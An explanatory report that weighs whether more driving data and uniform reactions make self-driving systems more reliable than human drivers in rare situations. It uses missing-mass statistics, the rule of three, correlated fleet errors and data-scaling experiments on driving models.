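# Do more data and consistent reactions make self-driving systems more reliable than human drivers in rare situations?

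## The claim and the terms it depends on

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within stated limits, such as certain cities or roads, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in more than ten American cities. Most cars on sale with self-driving features offer only supervised driver assistance, in which the system steers and brakes but a human must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is an example, though Tesla wants its customers' cars to drive without supervision.

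Both companies' systems learn to drive largely from examples. Their developers argue that this gives machines an advantage in rare situations, meaning those that an individual driver seldom or never meets. Engineers also call these edge cases. They use the term "long tail" for the very large number of situation types that are each rare but together make up a meaningful share of driving.

The strongest version of the argument is that a self-driving system should be more reliable than a person when something unusual happens, because it learns from far more driving and has no lapses. People learn to drive mostly from what happens to them, while a fleet pools what all its cars record. More training data therefore covers more rare situations, including many that no single driver would live long enough to see. The system also monitors every direction all the time and reacts uniformly, which prevents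 the errors people make when they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

Having more data and reacting consistently would show that self-driving systems are more reliable than human drivers in rare situations only if two other things are true. People must fail in these situations mainly because they lack experience of them or are not paying attention, and the systems must have no other weakness there that outweighs their advantages.

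### Who makes the argument

Waymo has compared its cars' mileage with human driving for almost a decade. When its cars passed 4 million miles, Waymo (2017) called experience "key" to making the technology safe and calculated that the average American would need nearly 300 years to drive as far. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) equated 170 million miles with 200 lifetimes of driving, or about 850,000 miles per lifetime. At the annual mileage implied by the 2017 comparison, that is a little over sixty years of driving. In September 2026, Waymo described its 270 million driverless miles as "over 300 human lifetimes of driving". The company also claims consistency, with the slogan that its technology "never gets drunk, tired, or distracted".

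Tesla uses both claims to sell its supervised system. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* has the headings "Trained on Once-In-A-Lifetime Scenarios" and "Always Attentive, Never Distracted", and the company says its fleet of over six million vehicles goes through a lifetime of driving scenarios every ten minutes.

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". He was replying to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, who had written on X that rivals could not catch up with Tesla through simulation and limited driving on real roads. Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk* also reports his older estimate that worldwide regulatory approval would take around 6 billion miles. Musk did not explain in his reply how he reached the new figure. His claim is stronger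 than "more data helps" because it names an amount that would be enough. According to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD*, Tesla passed that amount within months but still had no unsupervised version for its customers.

"Consistency" here means both constant attention, which is plainly an advantage, and uniformity, which means that every car with the same software reacts in the same way to the same input. Uniformity helps only when the reaction is right, because every car will also repeat a wrong reaction in the same situation. No two street scenes produce identical camera images, so even a perfectly repeatable system can react differently to two scenes that a person would call alike.

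### From sensors to steering

A driving system has to turn sensor data into movements of the steering, brakes and accelerator many times a second. Cameras pick up colours, signs and traffic lights; lidar measures distances by bouncing laser light off objects; radar tracks speeds and works through rain, fog and dust. Traditional systems process this data in stages. Perception identifies the objects, lanes and traffic signals in the scene. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

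In early systems, engineers built the stages separately, and a programmer decided what information each stage passed to the next. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a record for a nearby car, which might hold the car's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If the record had no field for a piece of information, the planner didn't receive it, even if it could have been useful.

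End-to-end training removes that bottleneck. The network proposes an action for a recorded scene, and a program compares it with the action in the recording, then sends the error backwards through the whole network to adjust every part. The perception layers therefore learn to pass on whatever helps the driving decision, including details that no programmer thought to list. In an interview cited by Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and doesn't specify the system's structure. Engineers can train a single network this way, or several connected ones.

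Tesla chose the undivided network. In a conference talk, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a design that takes in video and outputs the next action without having to list objects in between. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) gave the example of a puddle on a two-way road. It is sensible to steer around it through the empty oncoming lane, but a programmer would have to specify in advance how to weigh a splash against the risk of driving on the wrong side. A learned planner picks up that trade-off from examples. Elluswamy also claimed that the design is consistent in the sense that a single network takes a predictable time to compute, unlike branching code.

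Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system of several connected parts that the company trains. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar signals for fast reactions. A vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, runs alongside it. Waymo trained this model with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Waymo illustrates the vision-language model's contribution with the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside the vehicle may be physically clear, so a system that only measures free space would drive past, but the vision-language model can indicate that the fire is a reason to turn around.

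The model's information about burning vehicles comes partly from Gemini's general knowledge of the world, so for the strangest scenes Waymo relies in part on material that no car collected. Miles driven are only one source of competence, and perhaps not the main one when the scene is really new.

Detailed maps, a validation layer and remote staff can supplement the learned model. Waymo's cars store detailed street maps, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a "prior", meaning an additional input that helps in poor visibility and frees the onboard computer to process whatever has changed. Tesla doesn't use such maps, or lidar or radar. Waymo also has a separate validation layer that combines fixed rules with AI. It checks each path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. In remote assistance, staff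 elsewhere answer queries sent by a driverless vehicle or suggest a path, but don't steer it directly. A driverless car that gets through an unusual scene may therefore have had help from a person.

### Three meanings of "data"

Arguments about self-driving cars use one word for three different quantities.

Training data is the recorded or simulated driving from which the network learns. Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati's report on Elluswamy's talk, and Elluswamy said this is more than the company could ever store. Tesla's software therefore keeps only a small part of it. The software selects driving when triggers detect particular events, when small networks find particular scenes, or when what happened differs from what the model predicted.

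The company describes the result as over 100 years of driving scenarios. The figure of 500 years a day makes sense only if it means continuous driving, which works out to about 45 minutes per car. If the 100 years are counted the same way, they come to about 26 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour, well under one percent of 10 billion. So Musk's "miles of training data" are most plausibly the miles Tesla selects from, not the miles it trains on. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* raised a related doubt about whether miles count if much weaker software drove them, or if they were all in places without snow. Tesla's public counter is a poor measure of what the network has learned from, because it adds up miles with Full Self-Driving switched on, while the rare events that Elluswamy showed as training examples came from people driving by hand.

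Test miles are those that show how well a system drives. Waymo's 270 million rider-only miles, with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle, are test miles. The same mile can also be used for training. At Waymo, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives that become training data for the next version. A mile is evidence mainly about the software version that drove it, and it adds little to training if nothing unusual happened. Waymo also runs tens of billions of simulated miles, partly to encounter rare events before its cars do, which further complicates the count.

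"Data" can also mean the sensor data that the car reads as it drives. A Tesla has seven or eight cameras of five megapixels each, and Elluswamy estimated that thirty seconds of their output, with route and speed, comes to about 2 billion tokens, the small units that a network processes. The network must turn these into about two tokens, the next steering and the next acceleration. So much input is a reason to expect that the car will notice a pedestrian to its left, but it isn't evidence that training covered the situation. It also makes learning harder, because a network can easily find accidental patterns among 2 billion inputs that match the right action in the recordings but fail elsewhere. Elluswamy named this as one of the main difficulties of the design.

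### Rare for one driver, new to the whole fleet

Most drivers will see a child run into the road from behind a parked car only a few times in their lives or never, and some will be looking the wrong way when it happens. A large fleet encounters this routinely, so developers can collect hundreds of recordings, vary them in simulation and measure the response. Everyone also knows the right response, so the difficulty is almost entirely in reacting quickly enough. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

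Other situations are new to the fleet as well as to the driver. The car may have plenty of time to react, but its software has to work out what the scene means without a recording of anything closely similar. Which situations are new to the fleet depends on its size. The table uses Waymo's implied lifetime of 850,000 miles and the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June. The frequencies are illustrative, and the remaining figures are calculated from these inputs.

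| The situation occurs once in | Human drivers who meet it | A fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 850,000 miles | about once per lifetime | about five times a week |
| 100 million miles | about one in 120 | about twice a year |
| 10 billion miles | about one in 12,000 | about once in 48 years |

The argument from data is very strong for the situations in the top row and weak for those in the bottom row. A bigger fleet gathers data on rarer situations, but it still won't have seen them all. At the pace CleanTechnica calculated for Tesla's customers in late 2025, 1.5 billion miles in four months, a once-in-10-billion-miles event would occur about every two years. But if there are ten thousand different situations as rare as those in the bottom row, a car somewhere in the fleet will run into one of them every million miles on average, and for a long time nearly every one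 will be new to the fleet.

Critics have long questioned whether more data can prepare self-driving systems for rare situations. TechTalks' *Why deep learning won't give us level 5 self-driving cars* (2020) asked whether a driver who meets a stray elephant in the street needs to have seen earlier examples to know to take a detour. People rely on intuitive physics and guesses about what others intend. The article argued that neural networks only interpolate between examples they have seen, so no amount of data would make them trustworthy. It also described the opposing view, that a large enough network trained on a rich enough sample would have few gaps in what it can handle.

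Part of that critique is out of date. Its author did not expect driverless cars any time soon, though he allowed for services confined to tested areas, and such services now exist. Waymo's system also draws on general knowledge from outside driving, which he did not foresee in this form. Experiments would have to show whether that knowledge leads to the right manoeuvre in front of the elephant.

### Reliable in what sense, and compared with whom

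"More reliable" may mean fewer crashes of any kind, fewer crashes that seriously injure someone, or fewer wrong decisions. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a car that stops in front of a fire station and blocks the engines has made a wrong decision without crashing.

Crash rates are also a limited measure of reliability in rare situations because they average over all driving. As an invented example, suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, of which 0.1 happen in situations new to them, while a machine has 0.5 in ordinary driving and 0.5 in equally unfamiliar situations. The machine crashes 75 percent less often overall but five times as often in unfamiliar situations, which can't be seen from the overall rate. Separate evidence is therefore needed to judge whether driverless fleets crash less often and whether they cope with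 situations they have seldom or never met.

The human drivers used for comparison also vary. Waymo's published safety figures use an estimated crash rate for all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, in the places and on the types of road where its cars operate. Waymo defends this benchmark because it measures the effect on the roads as they are, which is the usual question about a new vehicle technology. To judge how a car avoids a collision, the company uses a stricter standard, a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). This is a model of a person who always watches the road ahead and is never sleepy or drunk. The company says such a driver "simply does not exist in the human population", as quoted in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo Suggests Its Autonomous Cars May Be Superhumanly Safe*.

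The choice of human driver determines which part of the argument a comparison can test. A self-driving system can outperform the average driver just by always paying attention, even if it has no special skill in rare situations. To outperform the NIEON driver, who is sober and attentive, it needs better sensing, faster reactions or better judgement. However, it is hard to calculate a crash rate for this stricter standard because no one records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

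Self-driving systems can also be compared with professional drivers or with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. A robotaxi most directly replaces a taxi or ride-hail driver, but Waymo knows of no public data on both crashes and miles driven for that group across a wide range of outcomes. There is also no agreement on how much safer than human drivers a system should be. In 2020 remarks that TechTalks quoted, Musk said he did not expect regulators to accept a system that was only as safe as people, and he left open whether it would have to be two, five or ten times as safe.

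## What probability theory says about data, rare situations and shared errors

A fleet's advantage in experience can be calculated from its mileage. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet encounters a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks, and one that occurs once in a billion miles about every five years.

A person gets far less practice. Licensed drivers in the United States averaged 13,735 miles in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's statistical overview, *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). At that rate, a person would drive about 820,000 miles in sixty years. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025), based on people's reports of the previous day's trips, gives 31.1 miles a day, or about 680,000 miles in sixty years. Waymo's comparisons imply slightly more miles than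 either source. At the Highway Administration's rate, about one driver in thirteen will ever encounter the situation that occurs once in 10 million miles, and about one in 1,200 will encounter the one that occurs once in a billion.

These are averages, and luck matters when events are few. If an event occurs on average once in $m$ miles, independently of what came before, the probability of driving $n$ miles without encountering it is $e^{-n/m}$. Waymo's fleet has about a one-in-three chance of going five years without encountering a situation that occurs once in a billion miles.

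Such a situation is rare for the fleet mainly because the fleet is still small. The AAA Foundation estimates that American drivers together cover 2.95 trillion miles a year, so something that happens once in a billion miles happens about eight times a day across the country. Waymo's cars do less than one ten-thousandth of the country's driving.

### The share of driving that is still new

A fleet can encounter thousands of types of rare situations and still miss many more. Its safety depends on how often it will encounter the types it has missed. Statisticians call this combined frequency of all unrecorded types the missing mass. The problem of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

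The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If we remove one observation from the record, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type occurred once. The proportion of observations for which this is true is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

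For example, suppose engineers sort 10,000 unusual situations from a fleet's records into types and find that 69 types occurred only once. The estimate is 69 divided by 10,000, so about 0.7 percent of the next unusual situations will be of a type missing from the records. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many types exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that whatever hasn't happened yet has a probability of zero.

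*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the total probability of unseen situations with a small relative error for every distribution. The Good-Turing estimate succeeds when the tail is heavy, meaning roughly that frequencies fall off as a power of rank, but it fails for some distributions in which they fall off faster. This limitation matters less for driving, because a heavy tail is also what makes the share of unseen situations large enough to worry about.

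A power law also shows how fast more data reduces the unseen share. Rank the types from most to least common, and suppose that the frequency of type $k$ is proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1. After $n$ observations, types with a frequency well above $1/n$ have almost certainly turned up, and types well below it mostly haven't. The boundary lies where $k^{-a}$ is about $1/n$, which is at rank $k \approx n^{1/a}$. The frequencies of all types beyond rank $k$ add up to a total proportional to $k^{1-a}$. Putting the boundary rank into that expression gives

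$$\text{unseen share} \propto n^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

With $a = 2$, the unseen share falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. 10,000 observations would include about 138 types, half of them seen only once, which gives the 69 in the example. A million observations would include about 1,380 types and reduce the unseen share from 0.7 to 0.07 percent.

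The table gives the result for other exponents. The last column compares a person who has driven 820,000 miles over a lifetime with a fleet that has driven 271 million miles, about 330 times as far.

| Exponent $a$ | Data needed to cut the unseen share to a tenth | The person's unseen share, as a multiple of the fleet's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times as much | 48 |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 18 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 7 |
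| 1.25 | 100,000 times as much | 3 |

At $a = 2$, a fleet with 330 times the experience runs into new situations 18 times less often per mile. This advantage is large, though much smaller than the difference in experience, and it shrinks as the tail gets heavier. Extending it is also slow, since at 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 130 years to drive a hundred times its present total.

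Whether the advantage makes the machine more reliable depends on how well each driver handles new situations. At $a = 2$, a person who mishandles 2 percent of new situations and a machine that mishandles 36 percent would make the same number of such errors per mile. These percentages are invented, but the machine would make more of these errors per mile than the person if its error rate in new situations were more than 18 times as high, and we can't infer that ratio from mileage.

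The formula assumes that types are distinct, that observations are independent and that frequencies stay fixed. But new kinds of vehicles and road layouts keep appearing, and a fleet that moves to a snowy city meets a different mix of situations. The formula also assumes that the training data is a fair sample of the driving. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently its training data included neither rain nor construction zones, and so contained few people in yellow raincoats, who aren't rare on the road.

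Driving situations may not follow a power law, and if they do, the exponent is uncertain. Training experiments have measured an exponent for how a driving model's average error falls with more data, but that is a different exponent, because the average mostly reflects common scenes.

The formula's most important simplification is that it counts every unseen type as a gap, even when a network could handle it by learning from similar examples. A car that has learned to avoid a mattress in its lane will probably avoid a sofa too. If similar examples let it handle nine in ten unseen types correctly, its errors fall to a tenth, the same reduction that a hundredfold increase in data would bring at $a = 2$. This is a strong reason to give a driving system general knowledge from outside driving, as Waymo does with Gemini. However, a fixed success rate of nine in ten doesn't change the exponent, so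 the next tenfold reduction still takes a hundred times the data.

Generalisation can also fail, because scenes that look alike may call for different actions. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on, but with the construction worker it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Each element is common in training data and only the combination is unusual, so sorting scenes by the objects in them would overstate the fleet's coverage.

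### From meeting a situation to learning it

A recording of a rare situation is useful only if training changes how the network behaves in that situation. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity also makes this harder. For each recorded scene, the training program calculates a gradient, the change in the network's parameters that would improve the result. It averages these gradients over many scenes before adjusting the parameters.

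Liu and Feng distinguish critical scenes, such as crashes and near-misses, which carry the information about safety, from ordinary scenes, whose contributions to the safety gradient average out to zero. The individual contributions from ordinary scenes aren't zero, so they add noise. If critical scenes make up a share $\rho$ of the data, the variance of the average gradient is at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary scenes. If one scene in a million is critical, the variance is therefore at least a million times as high. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, getting an equally clear signal would take at least a million times as many samples.

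The calculation assumes that gradients are about as large in ordinary scenes as in critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this plausible mainly early in training, when the parameters are still random. One might expect the noise to decrease as the network gets better at ordinary driving.

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), writing for Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, give a reason why more data may not make these systems more reliable in rare situations. Many ordinary scenes have more than one right answer, such as changing lanes now or a little later, but the recording contains only the driver's choice. Each training step on such a scene pushes the network towards the recorded choice, even if the network already gives both options their correct probabilities. Over $T$ training steps, these pushes add up like a random walk,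 producing noise proportional to $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. Examples of a rare situation with probability $p$ always push in the same direction, so their combined effect is proportional to $pT$. This effect exceeds the noise only once $T$ reaches about $1/(d\,p^2)$.

So a situation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to encounter but a hundred times as long to learn. Under the power law with $a = 2$, reducing the share of situations the network has not yet learned by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times as much for the share it has not yet encountered.

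Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof covers a deliberately simple network with a single hidden layer. They conjecture that deep networks would do even worse, but they don't prove it, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in casting doubt on rivals who rely on more data. In their model, scenes also appear in training as often as they occur in driving, but developers can select unusual events instead, as Tesla does. If critical scenes are one in a million on the road but make up one percent of the training set, Liu and Feng's factor falls from a million to a hundred.

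Selection therefore removes most of the curse of rarity for situations that the fleet has met and the software has recognised as critical. It can't help with situations that no car has met, because there are no recordings of them to select. Recognising critical situations is also difficult. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also has to learn from near-misses in which the car did the right thing. Only part of a crash recording is informative, since the minutes before anyone did anything dangerous are ordinary driving.

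### What miles can prove

Developers also use mileage as proof that a system is safe. The simplest such proof is a record with no fatal crashes. If fatal crashes occur at a rate of $r$ per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$, which drops to 5 percent when $rn$ is about 3. After $n$ miles without a fatal crash, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

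In *Driving to safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. They used human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, as listed in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it has a lower crash rate than people, and 3.9 million miles without an injury to show the same for injuries. For deaths, it would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is roughly the distance Waymo has now driven.

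Real fleets do have crashes, and a smaller improvement is much harder to prove. If a fleet's death rate were 20 percent below the human one, it would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. By the standard approximation, that gap is just large enough to rule out chance at the usual 95 percent level. At Waymo's pace, 5 billion miles would take 24 years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that fleets would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on the outcome measured and the level of proof required. They concluded that test driving alone could not show, before the cars went on sale, that they were safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

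The distances they calculated still hold, but their estimate that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years is out of date. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Paddock's remarks in GlobalSpec. Waymo's cars now drive that far in less than three days, so crash and injury rates can be estimated with ordinary statistics.

Even a large fleet's record provides little evidence about any one type of rare situation. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles will come up about 27 times in 271 million miles. Even if the fleet handled all 27 well, the rule of three would exclude only a failure rate above about one in nine. For a situation that occurs once in a billion miles, the expected number of encounters is 0.27, which provides almost no evidence. Pooling all types of unusual situations gives a larger sample. If together they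 come up once in 100,000 miles, the same record contains about 2,700 of them, enough to estimate their average failure rate precisely. But someone would have to find them in the records and judge each reaction, and the average could still hide a type that the system always gets wrong.

The rule of three also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Developers change their software often, and strictly speaking the count of miles restarts from zero with each release. At Waymo's pace, a version in service for eight weeks drives 32 million miles. Even if there were no deaths, those miles would only show that its death rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, which is almost nine times the human rate.

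This is too strict, because most of what made the previous version safe is probably still there. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message that a reliability researcher posted to a mailing list in December 2025, proposes asking how much confidence driving adds to what engineers already had. They start with some confidence because nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions. The researcher and colleagues later extended the method to changes in the car or its use, but found that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the initial confidence.

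Suppose engineers put the probability that an update contains a dangerous defect at 1 percent. If the defect would cause a crash once in 10 million miles, then 32 million miles without such a crash reduce the probability to about 0.04 percent. If it would cause a crash only once in a billion miles, the same driving reduces the probability only to 0.97 percent. Driving is therefore good at exposing common defects, but it barely changes engineers' confidence that an update has no rare ones, so they need other evidence for that.

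Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used a related example to question the habit of driving until something fails and then fixing it. A car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every fault that appears. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, each kind turns up about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, testing reveals only one percent of them, and the repaired car still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

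The developer counts about 1,000 surprises in both versions but can tell the versions apart by how often each kind of surprise repeats. If there are 100 kinds, almost none will have occurred exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the share of future surprises that will be new is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be one-offs, and the estimate is 99 percent. A developer who keeps a careful record of failures can therefore find out whether repairing them one by one is working. Koopman left open which version is closer to reality, with a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide about real-world driving.

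Tests can also target rare events directly. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of a car following another that brakes abruptly. Random tests would spend nearly all their time on harmless combinations of speed and distance. Engineers can instead simulate mostly dangerous combinations and then weight the results by how often each combination occurs in traffic. If they know which variables matter, this can replace an enormous amount of test driving. Liu and Feng found that most such methods could handle only short scenes with few other road users, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast. Koopman raises the more basic objection that a simulation contains only what somebody thought to include.

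### Errors that every car shares

Running identical software in many vehicles also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 vehicles meet the same kind of situation, and the probability of a wrong reaction is 1 percent. If 1,000 different people are driving and they err independently, about 10 will react wrongly, give or take 3. If all the vehicles run the same software and react in the same way, the 1 percent is the probability that the software has a defect in handling that situation. There is then a 99 percent chance that no vehicle reacts wrongly and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do.

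The expected number is 10 in both cases. Only the spread differs. For $m$ vehicles with an error probability $q$ and a correlation $c$ between the errors of any two of them, the variance of the total is

$$m\,q(1-q)\,[1+(m-1)c].$$

Real fleets and real people lie between independent drivers, whose correlation is zero, and perfectly uniform machines, whose correlation is one. No two cars encounter exactly the same scene, so a defect may show up in only some of them, while human drivers can all make the same mistake on a patch of black ice or at a confusing junction. In a large fleet, even a small correlation greatly increases the standard deviation. At $c = 0.1$ it is 32 in the example, ten times as large as for independent drivers.

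Uniformity alone therefore makes a fleet neither safer nor less safe on average, but it changes how failures are distributed. A uniform fleet handles most kinds of situation perfectly and fails repeatedly at a few, while people fail occasionally at nearly all of them. The fleet's repeated failures are easier to find and repair.

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles might drive 4 million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day per vehicle. Suppose a software defect makes every car react wrongly to a situation that occurs once in a million miles. A single car would encounter that situation about once in 14 years, so its owner might never notice the defect. The fleet would make the mistake about four times a week. If the developer needed six weeks to notice the pattern, correct the software and test the correction, the defect would cause about 24 errors before one update removed it from all the vehicles.

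If human drivers covering the same distance react wrongly to this situation only one time in ten, they make 0.4 errors a week and reach 24 after 60 weeks. Their errors continue after that, because a driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. So after little more than a year the fleet has made fewer errors in total, even though it started out ten times worse. Learning across the fleet is a better argument for self-driving cars than consistency itself, because it also applies when the consistent reaction is wrong.

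The benefit depends on how often the situation occurs. If it occurs once in a billion miles, the fleet will make its first mistake after about five years, and the repair will prevent a second one expected about five years later. In a fleet that did all of America's driving, the situation would occur eight times a day. The evidence would be available almost immediately, but the fleet would make about 340 errors in the six weeks before the repair arrived. Growth therefore speeds up the discovery of shared errors but increases the number that occur before the repair.

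Koopman warns that extra training on a failure doesn't always remove it. He suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour harder to correct, because engineers can't easily tell which examples would change it, but he calls this speculation. If each attempt at retraining has only a 50% chance of working, the expected number of errors in the 3,000-vehicle example doubles to 48. For a fault that can kill, even a few errors are too many, so developers have to learn from near-misses.

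*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) considers a safety argument of this kind, in which a developer watches for unusual events and near-misses and responds before a similar case causes harm. The paper notes that such an argument would have to deal with "correlated activation", meaning that many cars run into the same problem together. The six-week calculation assumes that encounters are spread evenly over time, but a power cut, flood or earthquake can put hundreds of cars into the same unfamiliar situation within minutes, before any repair can reach them. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* (Yoshida) reports that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December.

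An update that reaches every car at once can spread a new defect as quickly as it removes an old one. A developer can reduce this risk by trying the update on a few cars first, but the trial is again more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. A trial on 30 of the 3,000 vehicles would cover about 40,000 miles a week, so the cars would take almost six months on average to meet a situation that occurs once in a million miles.

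## Experiments on driving models trained with more data

Researchers measure how much extra data improves a driving model by training the same design on datasets of increasing size, then testing each version on recordings that were not used to train any of them. The test is usually open-loop, meaning that the model plans a path for a recorded scene and a program measures how far this path lies from the one the human driver took. The model's error is the average distance between the two paths over the next few seconds.

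In many fields of machine learning, the error is roughly $\beta x^{-c}$, where $x$ is the amount of data and $\beta$ and $c$ are positive constants. Every doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same percentage, and the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Developers can use this relationship, called a scaling law, to estimate from small experiments what the error would be with a larger dataset, as long as the relationship still holds at that size.

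Because $c$ describes average error, a model can improve steadily by this measure without getting better in rare situations. The measure also doesn't account for consequences, so a half-metre error that brings the car too close to a cyclist counts the same as one on an empty road.

### Error on recorded drives

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used 4 million recordings of human driving. The team came mainly from the carmaker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The recordings add up to about 30,000 hours, or 27 seconds each. The model receives images from seven cameras and lidar data, and plans the next six seconds. The researchers trained versions of it on between 10,000 and 4 million recordings and tested them on 1,300 others. With $X$ as the number of training recordings and $Y$ as the error on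 a normalised scale, the results fitted

$$Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188}.$$

Doubling the data therefore cuts the error by about 12 percent. Halving the error takes about 40 times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 200,000 times as much. Over the 400-fold range the researchers tested, the fitted error falls to about a third. They fitted the line to only a handful of models, so it is weak evidence of what would happen far beyond 4 million recordings.

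Extra data helped less in a study for the chip maker NVIDIA, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). Naumann, Gu and colleagues trained a small model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and tested it in areas absent from its training data. In the main experiment, the model used one front camera and planned three seconds ahead. The last doubling of the data, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the error at the end of the planned path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, less than 3 percent.

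A plain power law didn't fit these results well. The researchers had to add a constant, which represents the error that would remain even with unlimited data. From the fitted curve, they estimated how much more driving the model would need:

| Further reduction in error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 4,000 hours |
| 3 percent | about 29,000 hours |
| 5 percent | about 273,000 hours |

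By the same curve, unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7 percent. These estimates may be optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that the model would need about 4,800 hours to reach an error that took 8,192 hours.

Part of the problem was the size of the network. When Naumann and colleagues increased it from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the larger network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match what the smaller one had achieved with 8,192. However, a much larger network doesn't guarantee large gains from more data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model with 500 million parameters whose error fell from 0.880 metres with 500,000 video segments to 0.874 metres with 2 million. Both training runs had the same number of steps, so the model was trained on each segment less often in the larger dataset,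 which may have hidden some of the benefit.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment, which used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models receive the output of perception, such as the positions of road users, the lines on the road and the state of traffic lights, instead of camera images. They predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters and found that prediction error fell roughly as a power law of the computing power used in training. Here too, adding a constant improved the fit. The researchers suspect that the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified input explain the constant, but they couldn't rule out that some of it reflects behaviour nobody can predict.

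They also calculated how to divide a given amount of computing power between a bigger model and more data. The best model size grows with computing power with an exponent of 0.63, and the best number of training examples with an exponent of 0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For any given amount of computing power, the best driving model had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model and processed far more examples.

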